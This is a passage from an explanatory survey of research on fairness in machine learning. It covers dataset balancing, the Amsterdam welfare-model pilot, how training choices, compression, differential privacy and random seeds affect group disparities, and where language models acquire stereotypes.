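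Balancing also fails for reasons other than unlabelled clues. In *Unfair AI* (2022), Haider, Clifton and Zhou built an artificial college admissions dataset with two equally large groups, correct labels and the same share of qualified students in each group. Only test scores distinguish qualified students from unqualified ones in group A, and only grades do in group B. The average difference between qualified and unqualified students is 10 points in both cases, but the grades are noisier, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 2 for the test scores.

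The researchers trained one model for everyone, without group membership as a feature. The model gave more weight to test scores because they were the more reliable signal. The table shows the results for different shares of qualified students.

| Qualified students in each group | A accepted | B accepted | Unqualified A accepted | Unqualified B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 7.2% |
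| 50% | 49.9% | 49.4% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 75% | 78.3% | 85.6% | 13.6% | 61.3% |

When few students were qualified, the model accepted students only on strong evidence, which B's grades often didn't provide. The figures in the first row imply that it accepted about 84% of the qualified students in A and 40% of those in B. When most students were qualified, it accepted people unless there was strong evidence against them, so it let in many unqualified students from B. Haider and colleagues compare this to colleges that admit students who are likely to drop out with debts.

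The groups' acceptance rates were almost identical in the middle row, so a developer who checked only those rates would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers made grades as reliable as test scores, the two groups had nearly the same acceptance and error rates.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. With a quarter of the students qualified, a small decision tree accepted 21.7% of each group, although it still accepted more unqualified students from B. The original model's gap was larger when the college had places for only 10% of applicants. It then accepted 14.9% of A and 5.1% of B.

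This is introduced unfairness of the kind that Ashurst and colleagues described, and it arises in data that meet nearly every requirement people set for an unbiased dataset. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Haider and colleagues cite as evidence the COMPAS data, in which the number of juvenile felonies alone predicted reoffending with 61% accuracy for White defendants and 50% for Black defendants. But about 61% of the White defendants and 49% of the Black defendants had no recorded reoffence, so a model that always predicted no reoffence would do about as well. The difference in accuracy may therefore reflect the base rates more than how well the feature predicts reoffending.

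The researchers recommend finding better features for group B, with help from the people the model will affect. More balancing would do nothing, since the data are already balanced.

### Reweighting a welfare model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's city government tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and gave journalists access to the model. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age.

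The city wanted mistaken investigations to burden each group equally, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

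The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the association between nationality and the label. In testing, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

The city used the new model on nearly 1,600 applications in a live pilot in 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without getting noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the pilot that November.

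Nobody has established why the bias changed direction, and the reweighting may not have caused it. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports thinks this led the city to set the threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why some groups were affected more than others. The pilot's applicants may have differed from earlier ones, and with so few applications, the change could also be partly due to chance. Whatever the cause, the model's results were equal across groups in one test and unequal a few months later.

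In testing, the reweighting also widened two other gaps. Before it, 40% of the flags on Dutch citizens were mistaken, compared with 33% of those on other applicants. This gap grew as the city narrowed the gap in its chosen measure, as one would expect from the conflict between fairness measures. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents, and that gap grew too.

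Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women. Correcting that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Here again, each added characteristic multiplies the combinations to balance, in a dataset of 3,400 cases.

The city dropped Smart Check and went back to relying on its caseworkers, but the pilot's failure is a weak argument for human judgment because the caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

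### When does balancing work?

Balancing works best when the developer knows which attribute is misleading the model, has a label for it and has enough cases of every combination. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out more exact conditions and tested them on pictures of handwritten digits. The models had to decide whether a digit was small or large. Each picture had an added band of red or blue noise, whose color was linked to the answer in the training data but unrelated to it in the test data. A model's worst group is the combination of answer and color on which it did worst.

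| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Color linked with the answer | 72% | 38% |
| Same link, then balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, but an unlabelled green cross is also linked with the answer | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but the digit's size helps determine the color | 67% | 0% |

In the second row, balancing nearly solved the problem. Color had nothing to do with the shape of the digit, so it didn't help the model once balancing had removed the link between color and digit in the data. The researchers could no longer recover the color from the model's internal representation of a picture.

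In the third row, the green cross plays the same role as the children in the cooking pictures. Balancing by color still lets the model use the cross as a shortcut. Schrouff and colleagues think hidden factors like this explain the results of Wang and colleagues.

The problem in the last row is different because the digit's size helps determine the color. The noise is blue if the digit is large, if a second attribute is present, or both, and red otherwise. Suppose the developer balances the dataset perfectly, so that half the digits are large and half of each size have the attribute. Every red picture still contains a small digit, and two thirds of the blue pictures contain a large one, so the color remains useful for predicting the size.

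Real photographs gave a result between these extremes. In the CelebA celebrity pictures, about half of the women are blond but only about 7% of the men. Training a hair-color model on a balanced sample cut the gap in error rates between men and women by about half. The model's overall accuracy on balanced test data rose from 79% to 84%, and its accuracy in the worst group rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall figure.

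Schrouff and colleagues cite experiments in which balancing did as well as more complicated techniques designed to make models fairer or more reliable. They also cite promising results from retraining only part of a large model on balanced data. This approach seems to depend on the model having already learned good representations from a large dataset. When several attributes are involved, they recommend a method that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed for models that link images with text. It balances all the recorded attributes instead of just one, but it can't correct for attributes nobody recorded.

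More recent results are also mixed. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) trained models on colored digits, 99% of which had the usual color for that digit. Training on a balanced subset, or giving the rare colors more weight, greatly reduced the models' reliance on color, while training on a random subset did not. They call this a toy example and warn that discarding too much data may amplify bias.

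*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that showing a model equal numbers of men and women at each step of training cut the gap between the model's average predictions for men and women about tenfold on a standard dataset for predicting income. But in *MultiFair* (2025), balancing the groups made little difference to a medical model, perhaps because its training method already aimed at equal performance across groups and left less for balancing to correct.

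Adding cases avoids the main drawback of discarding them. *FairGen* (2026) used an image generator to create extra medical images and narrowed the gaps between groups, mainly by improving results for the weaker group. In one comparison, the score for male patients rose from 0.71 to 0.74, much closer to the score for female patients.

But a model can do worse on a larger group than on a smaller one. *FairLLaVA* (2026) examined models that write reports on chest X-rays. White patients were the largest racial group in one of the datasets, yet none of the standard models did best on them. The models almost always did best on Black patients, who were less than half as numerous. Balancing this dataset by discarding X-rays of White patients might have made the results for those patients worse.

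*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that no theory yet predicts how a given change to the training data will alter a model's bias, so developers still have to resample by trial and error. The conditions that Schrouff and colleagues found are a partial exception, because developers can use them to predict some failures from a causal diagram. But developers rarely have a complete diagram for ordinary photographs or welfare applications.

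## What do the training method and the model's design add?

Developers can rarely balance everything in their data, but they decide how large to make a model, how to train it and when to stop. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that these decisions affect how much harm a model does. This is the argument behind "learning bias" in Suresh and Guttag's list of harms.

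### Hooker's argument

Bias in data is hard to correct. Balancing a dataset requires labels for every attribute that causes a problem and for its proxies, and developers who use large collections of images, text or video rarely have these labels. Datasets also sort people into racial categories inconsistently, and many people find questions about such attributes intrusive. Some bias will therefore remain in the data, and the harm it does depends partly on the model.

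Hooker next argues that standard loss functions reward accuracy and ignore fairness, privacy and model size, even though pursuing accuracy also changes them. Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Most real datasets have a few common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. If a protected group's patterns are in the tail, any choice that makes the model worse on rare patterns will hurt that group most.

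Hooker concludes that some designs are less harmful than others, and that changing the design is often easier than labelling all the data. The argument depends on the claim that ordinary design choices hurt rare cases most, and Hooker's main examples are short training, compression and privacy protection. It assumes imperfect data, so it doesn't show that a model would treat groups unequally if its data were faultless.

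### Why models learn rare patterns late

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a model's numbers in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the average loss changes fastest. Suppose that one clue predicts the label for 97% of cases and a different clue predicts it for the other 3%. The model has a weight for each clue, and both weights start at zero. With half the squared error as the loss, each step closes this fraction of the distance a weight still has to go:

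step size × share of cases × (strength of the clue)²,

where the strength is the size of the feature's value, such as the contrast of a mark in a photograph. If both clues have a strength of 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step closes 9.7% of the distance for the common clue and 0.3% for the rare one. The model has learned 90% of the common clue's weight after 23 steps, but needs 766 steps to learn as much of the rare one.

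A developer who stops training after 50 steps gets a model that has learned over 99% of the first weight and 14% of the second. By then the average loss has fallen by about 98%, so training looks almost complete. Developers often stop early because a model that trains too long may fit the noise in its data. They can't easily keep the model from fitting noise while still letting it learn rare patterns, since a wrong label can look just like one.

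### What compression and privacy remove first

Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero, and quantization stores its numbers less precisely. Both compress the model so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved differently on a small set of images. Compression harmed performance most on rare kinds of image. This harm is easy to miss in overall accuracy, because if a group supplies 1% of the test cases, a model can get all of them wrong and lose at most one percentage point.

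Many of the affected images were unusual or noisy, and people found them hard too, so not every loss is a sign of unfairness. But Hooker reports that later experiments also showed disproportionate losses for rare groups defined by gender and age. Hooker suggests comparing a model's predictions before and after compression to find difficult cases for a person to check, which can be done even if nobody has recorded each case's group.

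Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, which makes that record harder to extract later. At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each record and shortens any that exceed a limit, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the total.

Suppose a training step uses 95 cases from a group the model already handles well, each with a gradient of length 0.5, and five cases from a rare group, each with a gradient of length 4 because the model is still badly wrong about them. The rare group supplies 20 of the total length of 67.5, or about 30%. If each gradient's length is limited to 1, the rare group supplies 5 of 52.5, or about 10%. The noise has to be large enough to hide one person's contribution, so it can easily hide five people's.

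Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. Accuracy tended to fall most for groups on which the model trained without it was already less accurate.

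In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on common classes and by 68 on a rare one. But on two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. In one case men lost more than women, although the model trained without privacy had been less accurate for women.

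How unequally private training affects different groups also depends on the method. A survey, *SoK* (2023), describes a comparison of DP-SGD with PATE, a method that trains several models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on the labels for a final model. PATE's effect was less unequal at a similar level of privacy. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) narrowed the gaps by including more cases from rare groups in DP-SGD training, but overall accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs fell by about 8 points.

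### Why training reaches the majority first

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, developed a general theory of the delay in learning about minorities. They write the total loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority's cases and L₀ from the minority's. A "stereotypical" predictor is one that training on L₁ alone could settle on, and a "representative" predictor is one that training on L could settle on. If L₀ is small enough, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative partner, at a distance of at most

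4τ / δ,

where τ limits the size of the minority's gradient and curvature, and δ measures how sharply the majority's loss curves near its solutions. The smaller the minority, the closer the two predictors are.

When the model is far from any solution, the majority supplies nearly all of the gradient, so almost every step that lowers L also lowers L₁. The minority's contribution begins to matter only when the model is near a stereotypical predictor, where the majority's contribution has shrunk. By then the whole gradient is tiny, so the steps are too.

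An example from the paper has one adjustable number, x. The majority's loss is L₁ = x²/2, and the minority's is L₀ = 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0 and the total loss at about x = 0.0099. At a starting point of x = −2, the gradient has a size of 2.03, of which the minority contributes 0.03. At x = 0, only the minority's 0.01 remains, so the gradient is about 200 times smaller. With a step size of 0.01, the model takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 227 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the total loss's minimum.

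More generally, Bachoc and colleagues prove that reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε takes at least

(1 / Λ) × log(1 / ε)

of extra training time, where Λ is the greatest curvature of the loss. The result describes an unlucky path that runs into a stereotypical predictor, and other paths can avoid it. Longer training also can't always help. In the example, even the finished model barely serves the minority, whose own best value is 1, because one number has to suit everyone. A large network can do better because it has spare weights for the minority's patterns.

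The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs of each of ten kinds of object or animal. They removed photographs from one class and trained networks until overall accuracy reached 90%. The table shows how much more training the networks needed to reach 90% accuracy on the reduced class as well.

| Network and its adjustable numbers | 50 photographs kept | 500 kept | 1,500 kept | 4,000 kept |
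|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18, 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101, 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

Larger networks caught up sooner, but all of them needed extra training unless the class was nearly complete. The delay depends on more than a group's size. In census data, women with high incomes made up 3% of the training cases, and a network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them. For bluish satellite images, also about 3% of their dataset, the figure was 45%.

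Another experiment shows that the two kinds of predictor can have very similar weights. The researchers trained a network on the majority alone, then on the full dataset, in which the minority made up 3%. The network took an average of 469 further passes through the data to reach the representative predictor, although its weights changed by only about 0.6%.

These figures mostly describe accuracy on the training cases. They show when a network has fitted the minority's examples, not how well it would classify new ones. A network could fit those examples by memorizing 50 photographs. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that very large networks can pick up misleading correlations.

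### Deeper image generators

Deeper models can also exaggerate a majority in their training data. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models of different depths on the CelebA photographs, 58.3% of which show women, and then generated 10,000 images.

| Encoding blocks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of women | 59.7% | 60.8% | 62.8% | 69.6% | 71.2% |

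The deepest model exaggerated the share of women by nearly 13 percentage points. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.2% women, so depth seems to matter more than size. Deeper models also produced fewer of the rarer digit when generating handwritten sixes and nines.

Hakemi and colleagues compare depth to the number of examples a method uses to produce an answer. Suppose 60% of the examples show women, and the method picks some at random and goes with the majority. With one example, the answer is "woman" 60% of the time, with five about 68%, and with eleven about 75%. If the examples show equal numbers of men and women, the share of "woman" answers stays at 50% however many the method uses. In the researchers' own illustration, a 50–50 split also stayed almost unchanged.

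The comparison simplifies what a diffusion model does, but the share of women rose at every depth, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Making models shallower could expose private photographs, because an image generator's pictures seemed to draw on fewer training examples when the researchers bypassed its most abstract part.

### Equal accuracy, unequal treatment

Training can lead to many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls this problem underspecification. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the test cases, and one model gets 10% of them wrong while another gets 40% wrong. Their overall accuracy differs by only 0.6 percentage points, and a slight advantage on everyone else would cancel that out. An arbitrary choice then decides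 which model people get. It could be the choice of random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the cases.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model to 460 hours of audiobooks six times, changing only the random seed. On new audiobook recordings, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the models.

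The researchers also varied how coarsely the model summarized the sound. On one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, the seed explained 85% of the variation and the coarseness 8%. For gaps by age and gender, the coarseness explained much more than the seed. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings weakened the effect of the seed but didn't remove it. Training for three passes through the data instead of one made the gaps vary more between seeds. More passes through the same data may therefore help a model learn about a minority, as Bachoc and colleagues found, without making the gaps depend less on the seed.

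The random seed also affects fairness in other kinds of model. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) found that changing the seed varied one toxic-comment classifier's gap in error rates from 0.11 to 0.30 but hardly changed its accuracy. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that, with face photographs, the seed affected fairness more than any of the training settings the study varied.

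One response is to train many models and combine them. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues trained models on many random samples of the COMPAS data. Single models often had quite different error rates for different groups, but the average over all the models was close to fair. If a developer trains only one model, the fairness they report may therefore be mostly due to chance.

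### Can careful tuning replace special methods?

Researchers usually compare the many training methods meant to reduce bias with ordinary training. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) suspected that many of these comparisons were unfair because nobody had tuned the ordinary models properly. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, they compared ordinary training with about a dozen other methods on seven image datasets, searched for good settings for each and averaged the results over five runs.

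The table shows four of the datasets. RandAugment randomly changes the training pictures, such as by rotating them or altering their colors. GapReg adds a penalty to the loss for differences between groups. The first number is the overall score (accuracy for the first two tasks, AUROC for the skin tasks, both out of 100), and the second is the gap between groups in points.

| Task and groups | Ordinary training | RandAugment | GapReg |
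|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, men and women | 86.6 / 6.8 | 86.7 / 6.8 | 85.6 / 5.9 |
| Visible face, men and women | 67.6 / 4.3 | 67.8 / 3.8 | 67.0 / 6.3 |
| Skin cancer, younger and older people | 88.4 / 4.1 | 89.1 / 5.0 | 85.0 / 3.1 |
| Skin cancer, lighter and darker skin | 89.7 / 2.9 | 91.3 / 2.5 | 89.6 / 1.8 |

No method did best on every dataset, and many were no better overall than well-tuned ordinary training. GapReg narrowed the gap in skin cancer detection between younger and older people by making the results worse for both. RandAugment, which isn't designed to reduce bias, raised the overall score on all seven datasets, but the gap between groups grew slightly or moderately on five of them. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they want to improve fairness without harming any group. A developer who cares mainly about equality might disagree.

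The training settings that mattered most were the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into steps), its step size and whether the network was first trained on another dataset. Network depth had a weaker and less consistent effect than in the experiments with diffusion models, perhaps because a classifier works from a real image instead of generating one.

Tan and colleagues chose the best ordinary model based on results for each group. A developer who tuned only for overall accuracy, without group labels, might have chosen a less fair one.

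### Are these still data problems?

People who blame the data can reasonably reply to Hooker that most of these effects depend on some group having few examples, so they would shrink if developers collected enough. In the experiments by Bachoc and colleagues, the delay disappeared once the class had 80% of its photographs. In Hakemi and colleagues' illustration, proportions were exaggerated only when they were unequal. More varied recordings also made speech models less dependent on the seed.

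*BRIDGE the Gap* studied automated scoring of science tests. In its data, high-scoring answers by students learning English made up less than 1% of all answers, and a model trained on this data tended to underrate such students. The researchers had a language model rewrite strong answers by other students in the style of English learners, then added these to the training data. This reduced the bias about as much as adding real answers did, without making the scoring less accurate overall.

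When two models learn from the same data but treat a group differently, the data can't explain the difference. A shortage of examples makes harm possible, but the random seed, the privacy method or when training stops determines how much of it occurs. Developers also may never have enough examples of every group, since some combination of attributes will always be rare.

Balanced data don't always remove the effect of design either. In the earlier example with two clues, suppose each group supplies half the cases, but one group's clue is only a quarter as strong. Each step then closes 0.1 × 0.5 × (1/4)², or about 0.3%, of the remaining distance for that clue, so the model learns it about as slowly as it learned the clue that appeared in only 3% of cases.

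Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a model on photographs from two equally large groups, with no association between group and label. In one group, the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals. In the other, it had to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which is harder. The model eventually classified every training picture correctly in both groups, but it was less accurate on new pictures from the harder group.

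Some gap in performance between the groups is unsurprising, because one group's task is harder. Bell and Sagun therefore also trained a separate model on each group, and divided the gap from joint training by the gap from separate training. For example, if separate models score 90% and 80%, and a joint model scores 92% and 77%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 15, an amplification factor of 1.5. They found amplification in their constructed task, in age estimation across racial groups, and in recognizing household objects across income levels. The amount of amplification depended on the network's architecture, its number of weights, and how long it was trained.

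Developers can't work out from the dataset alone how many examples a harder group needs, because a collection that is large enough for one network may be too small for another. Bell and Sagun got promising early results from collecting more data, which fits the idea that the harder group simply needs more examples. But they also found that the cases that are hard for one network are not always hard for another. The distance between the average pictures of two classes, a measure that uses only the data, explained about 6% of the variation in how well one network told the classes apart.

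## Where do language models get their biases, and does cleaning the data remove them?

A language model's training data is too large for anyone to check or balance by hand. The largest dataset behind OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all of their training data, takes up 22.4 terabytes. A language model also learns from several datasets in turn, and a bias in the finished model could come from any of them.

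The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and other text. OLMo 2's developers followed it with mid-training, which continues the same task on a smaller, better-filtered collection. Post-training then turns the model into a chatbot. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on examples of requests and good answers, then train it to favor the better of two answers. Some also train it on problems that a program can grade.

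### Measuring a stereotype with pairs of sentences

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed biases through all of these stages. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most of their evidence comes from two sets of English sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). In one example, a sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and its partner replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The researchers compute how probable the model finds each sentence, adjust for length, and count the pairs in which the stereotype wins:

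bias score = share of pairs with log P(stereotype) / length > log P(opposite) / length.

A score of 50% means that the model favors stereotypes and their opposites equally often. The score doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a model that favors every stereotype only slightly scores 100%.

An unbiased model won't necessarily score 50% on CrowS-Pairs. OLMo 2's smallest model scored 46% overall, 57% on gender and 21% on religion before any training, when its weights were random and it could not have learned a stereotype. A likely reason is that the two sentences in a pair break into different numbers of tokens, which affects their probabilities regardless of meaning. Changes in a model's score are therefore easier to interpret than the score itself.

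Another benchmark, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions instead. In one, a janitor and a scientist discuss how they got their jobs, and the model must identify who failed classes in high school. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that hasn't learned to answer the questions and always picks "A" gets a bias score of about zero and looks fair.

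### Stereotypes arrive early

The CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, rose from 46% to 56% in the first 10,000 steps of pretraining and to 58% by step 20,000. Yahia and colleagues found that the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. The overall score then stayed fairly level through every later stage, although some kinds of bias shifted a little.

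The model's ability to predict ordinary text improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suspect that both changes have the same cause, because a model that learns which words go together also learns which groups people mention alongside which traits. To check, they counted words in samples of the pretraining text and calculated

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))],

where P(u, v) is how often the words u and v appear within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" and "lazy" appeared together four times as often as chance would predict, their PMI would be 2. If "Italy" and "diligent" appeared together twice as often, theirs would be 1, and the text would lean toward the stereotype by 1.

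The model tended to lean further toward a stereotype where the text did, even after the researchers adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. This relationship was absent before training and present from step 2,000 onward, in both OLMo 2 and the older Pythia family of models.

This is a correlation, but it fits the way these models learn. It also suggests why bias is hard to clean out of the data. Counting nearby words does not distinguish an article that mocks a stereotype from one that repeats it, and neither article has to contain an error or an insult.

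### Twenty-five recipes for the training data

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that had the same design and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, but with different pretraining data. The table shows some of the results. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM are large collections of mostly web text.

| Pretraining data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |
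| Dolma without Flan, a set of language tasks | 55.28% | 61.40% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM, top 10% by the same filter | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM, top 3% by a filter for educational text | 52.00% | 59.97% |

Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing Flan lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score and raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. The quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one collection and lowered it by 1.85 on another. Mixing collections also had unpredictable effects. A blend of three parts DCLM to one part Dolma scored 63.49% on StereoSet, higher than either collection alone.

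Many of these differences may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals before and after the quality filter overlap on both collections. In a separate comparison, the CrowS-Pairs scores of ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed spanned 3.94 points, more than either of the quality filter's effects. The drop of about 7 points with the educational filter is harder to attribute to chance, so filtering can apparently make a difference. But that filter discards most of the text, and the model's StereoSet score was still about 60%.

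The seed can matter a great deal for particular kinds of bias. Scores for physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65% across the ten seeds, but CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of this kind, so that is a difference of 14 sentence pairs. A developer couldn't solve the problem by choosing a good seed, because the seeds that came closest to 50% on one benchmark were not the closest on the other.

### Cleaning that works in small models

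More targeted changes to the data have had clearer results. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Each model took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a language model from 2018. This let the researchers retrain from scratch after each change and run controls that would be too expensive with a large model.

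In one experiment, researchers copied every sentence that had a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy, so "he is a doctor" would be joined by "she is a doctor". This made the dataset 59% larger. The resulting model was clearly less biased on the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and after enough training it was almost as good at language. Adding the same number of random duplicates barely reduced the bias, so the improvement came from the swapping. The result held across four random seeds.

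Trhlik and colleagues also tried two ways of handling the 3.4% of sentences that a program had marked as toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences made the model just as much worse at language but did not reduce bias as much. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely did little to reduce bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own biases, but a polite sentence can also keep the association that made the original harmful.

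A model randomly changed the race or gender of people mentioned throughout the training text, which weakened the link between groups and topics. Training on the rewritten text reduced bias more than gender swapping did, and slightly improved the trained model's language.

These experiments are the best evidence here that cleaning helps, because the researchers changed the data and kept everything else the same. But the models fill in missing words instead of holding conversations, and Trhlik and colleagues say larger models still need testing. The toxicity result also depends on how well a program recognizes toxic text, and crude filters can remove a lot of harmless writing by minorities.

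### How much can post-training change?

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training, which would take much less work than cleaning the web text, mostly left the biases they measured in place. They studied models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families. They added random noise to the words that named a group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored its original internal signals one location at a time to see which brought the preference back. The same locations mattered before and after post-training. Signals copied from the earlier version of a model into the later one restored the preference about as well as the later model's own.

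The strength of the preferences did change somewhat. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and sentence probabilities may not reflect how a chatbot answers people, which is what post-training mainly changes.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, the errors of reasoning that psychologists study in people. A model shows the framing effect, for example, if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo and Google's T5, on the instructions its own developers had used and on those used for the other model. They repeated this with three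 random seeds and measured 32 biases in every model.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and random groups scored 0.01, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. The pattern was the same in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.10 is still a loose fit, so much of the variation has some other explanation.

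Fine-tuning still had large effects. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both models scored close to zero after pretraining. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. Pretraining seems to leave a tendency that fine-tuning then brings out. But T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so the tendency could come from the models' design rather than their pretraining text.

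In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe a cruder fix. The image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly images of white men for words like "CEO", so OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but left the model itself as biased as before.

### Counting political opinions

Political bias is a useful test of the idea that models repeat their data, because researchers can look for opinions in both the data and the models. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about a million English documents from OLMo 2's training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

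| Stage | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Mid-training | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Training on preferences | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they subtracted the number of documents opposed from the number in favor and divided by the total. The models' positions correlated strongly with these figures (0.90 on average).

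The correlation was already 0.88 for the model after only pretraining and mid-training, which suggests that its opinions formed early. But the datasets from different stages lean in similar directions on many issues, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The correlation is also based on only eight issues, and the program that identified documents' positions was only moderately accurate. The model had a clear position on foreign policy, although the pretraining data did not.

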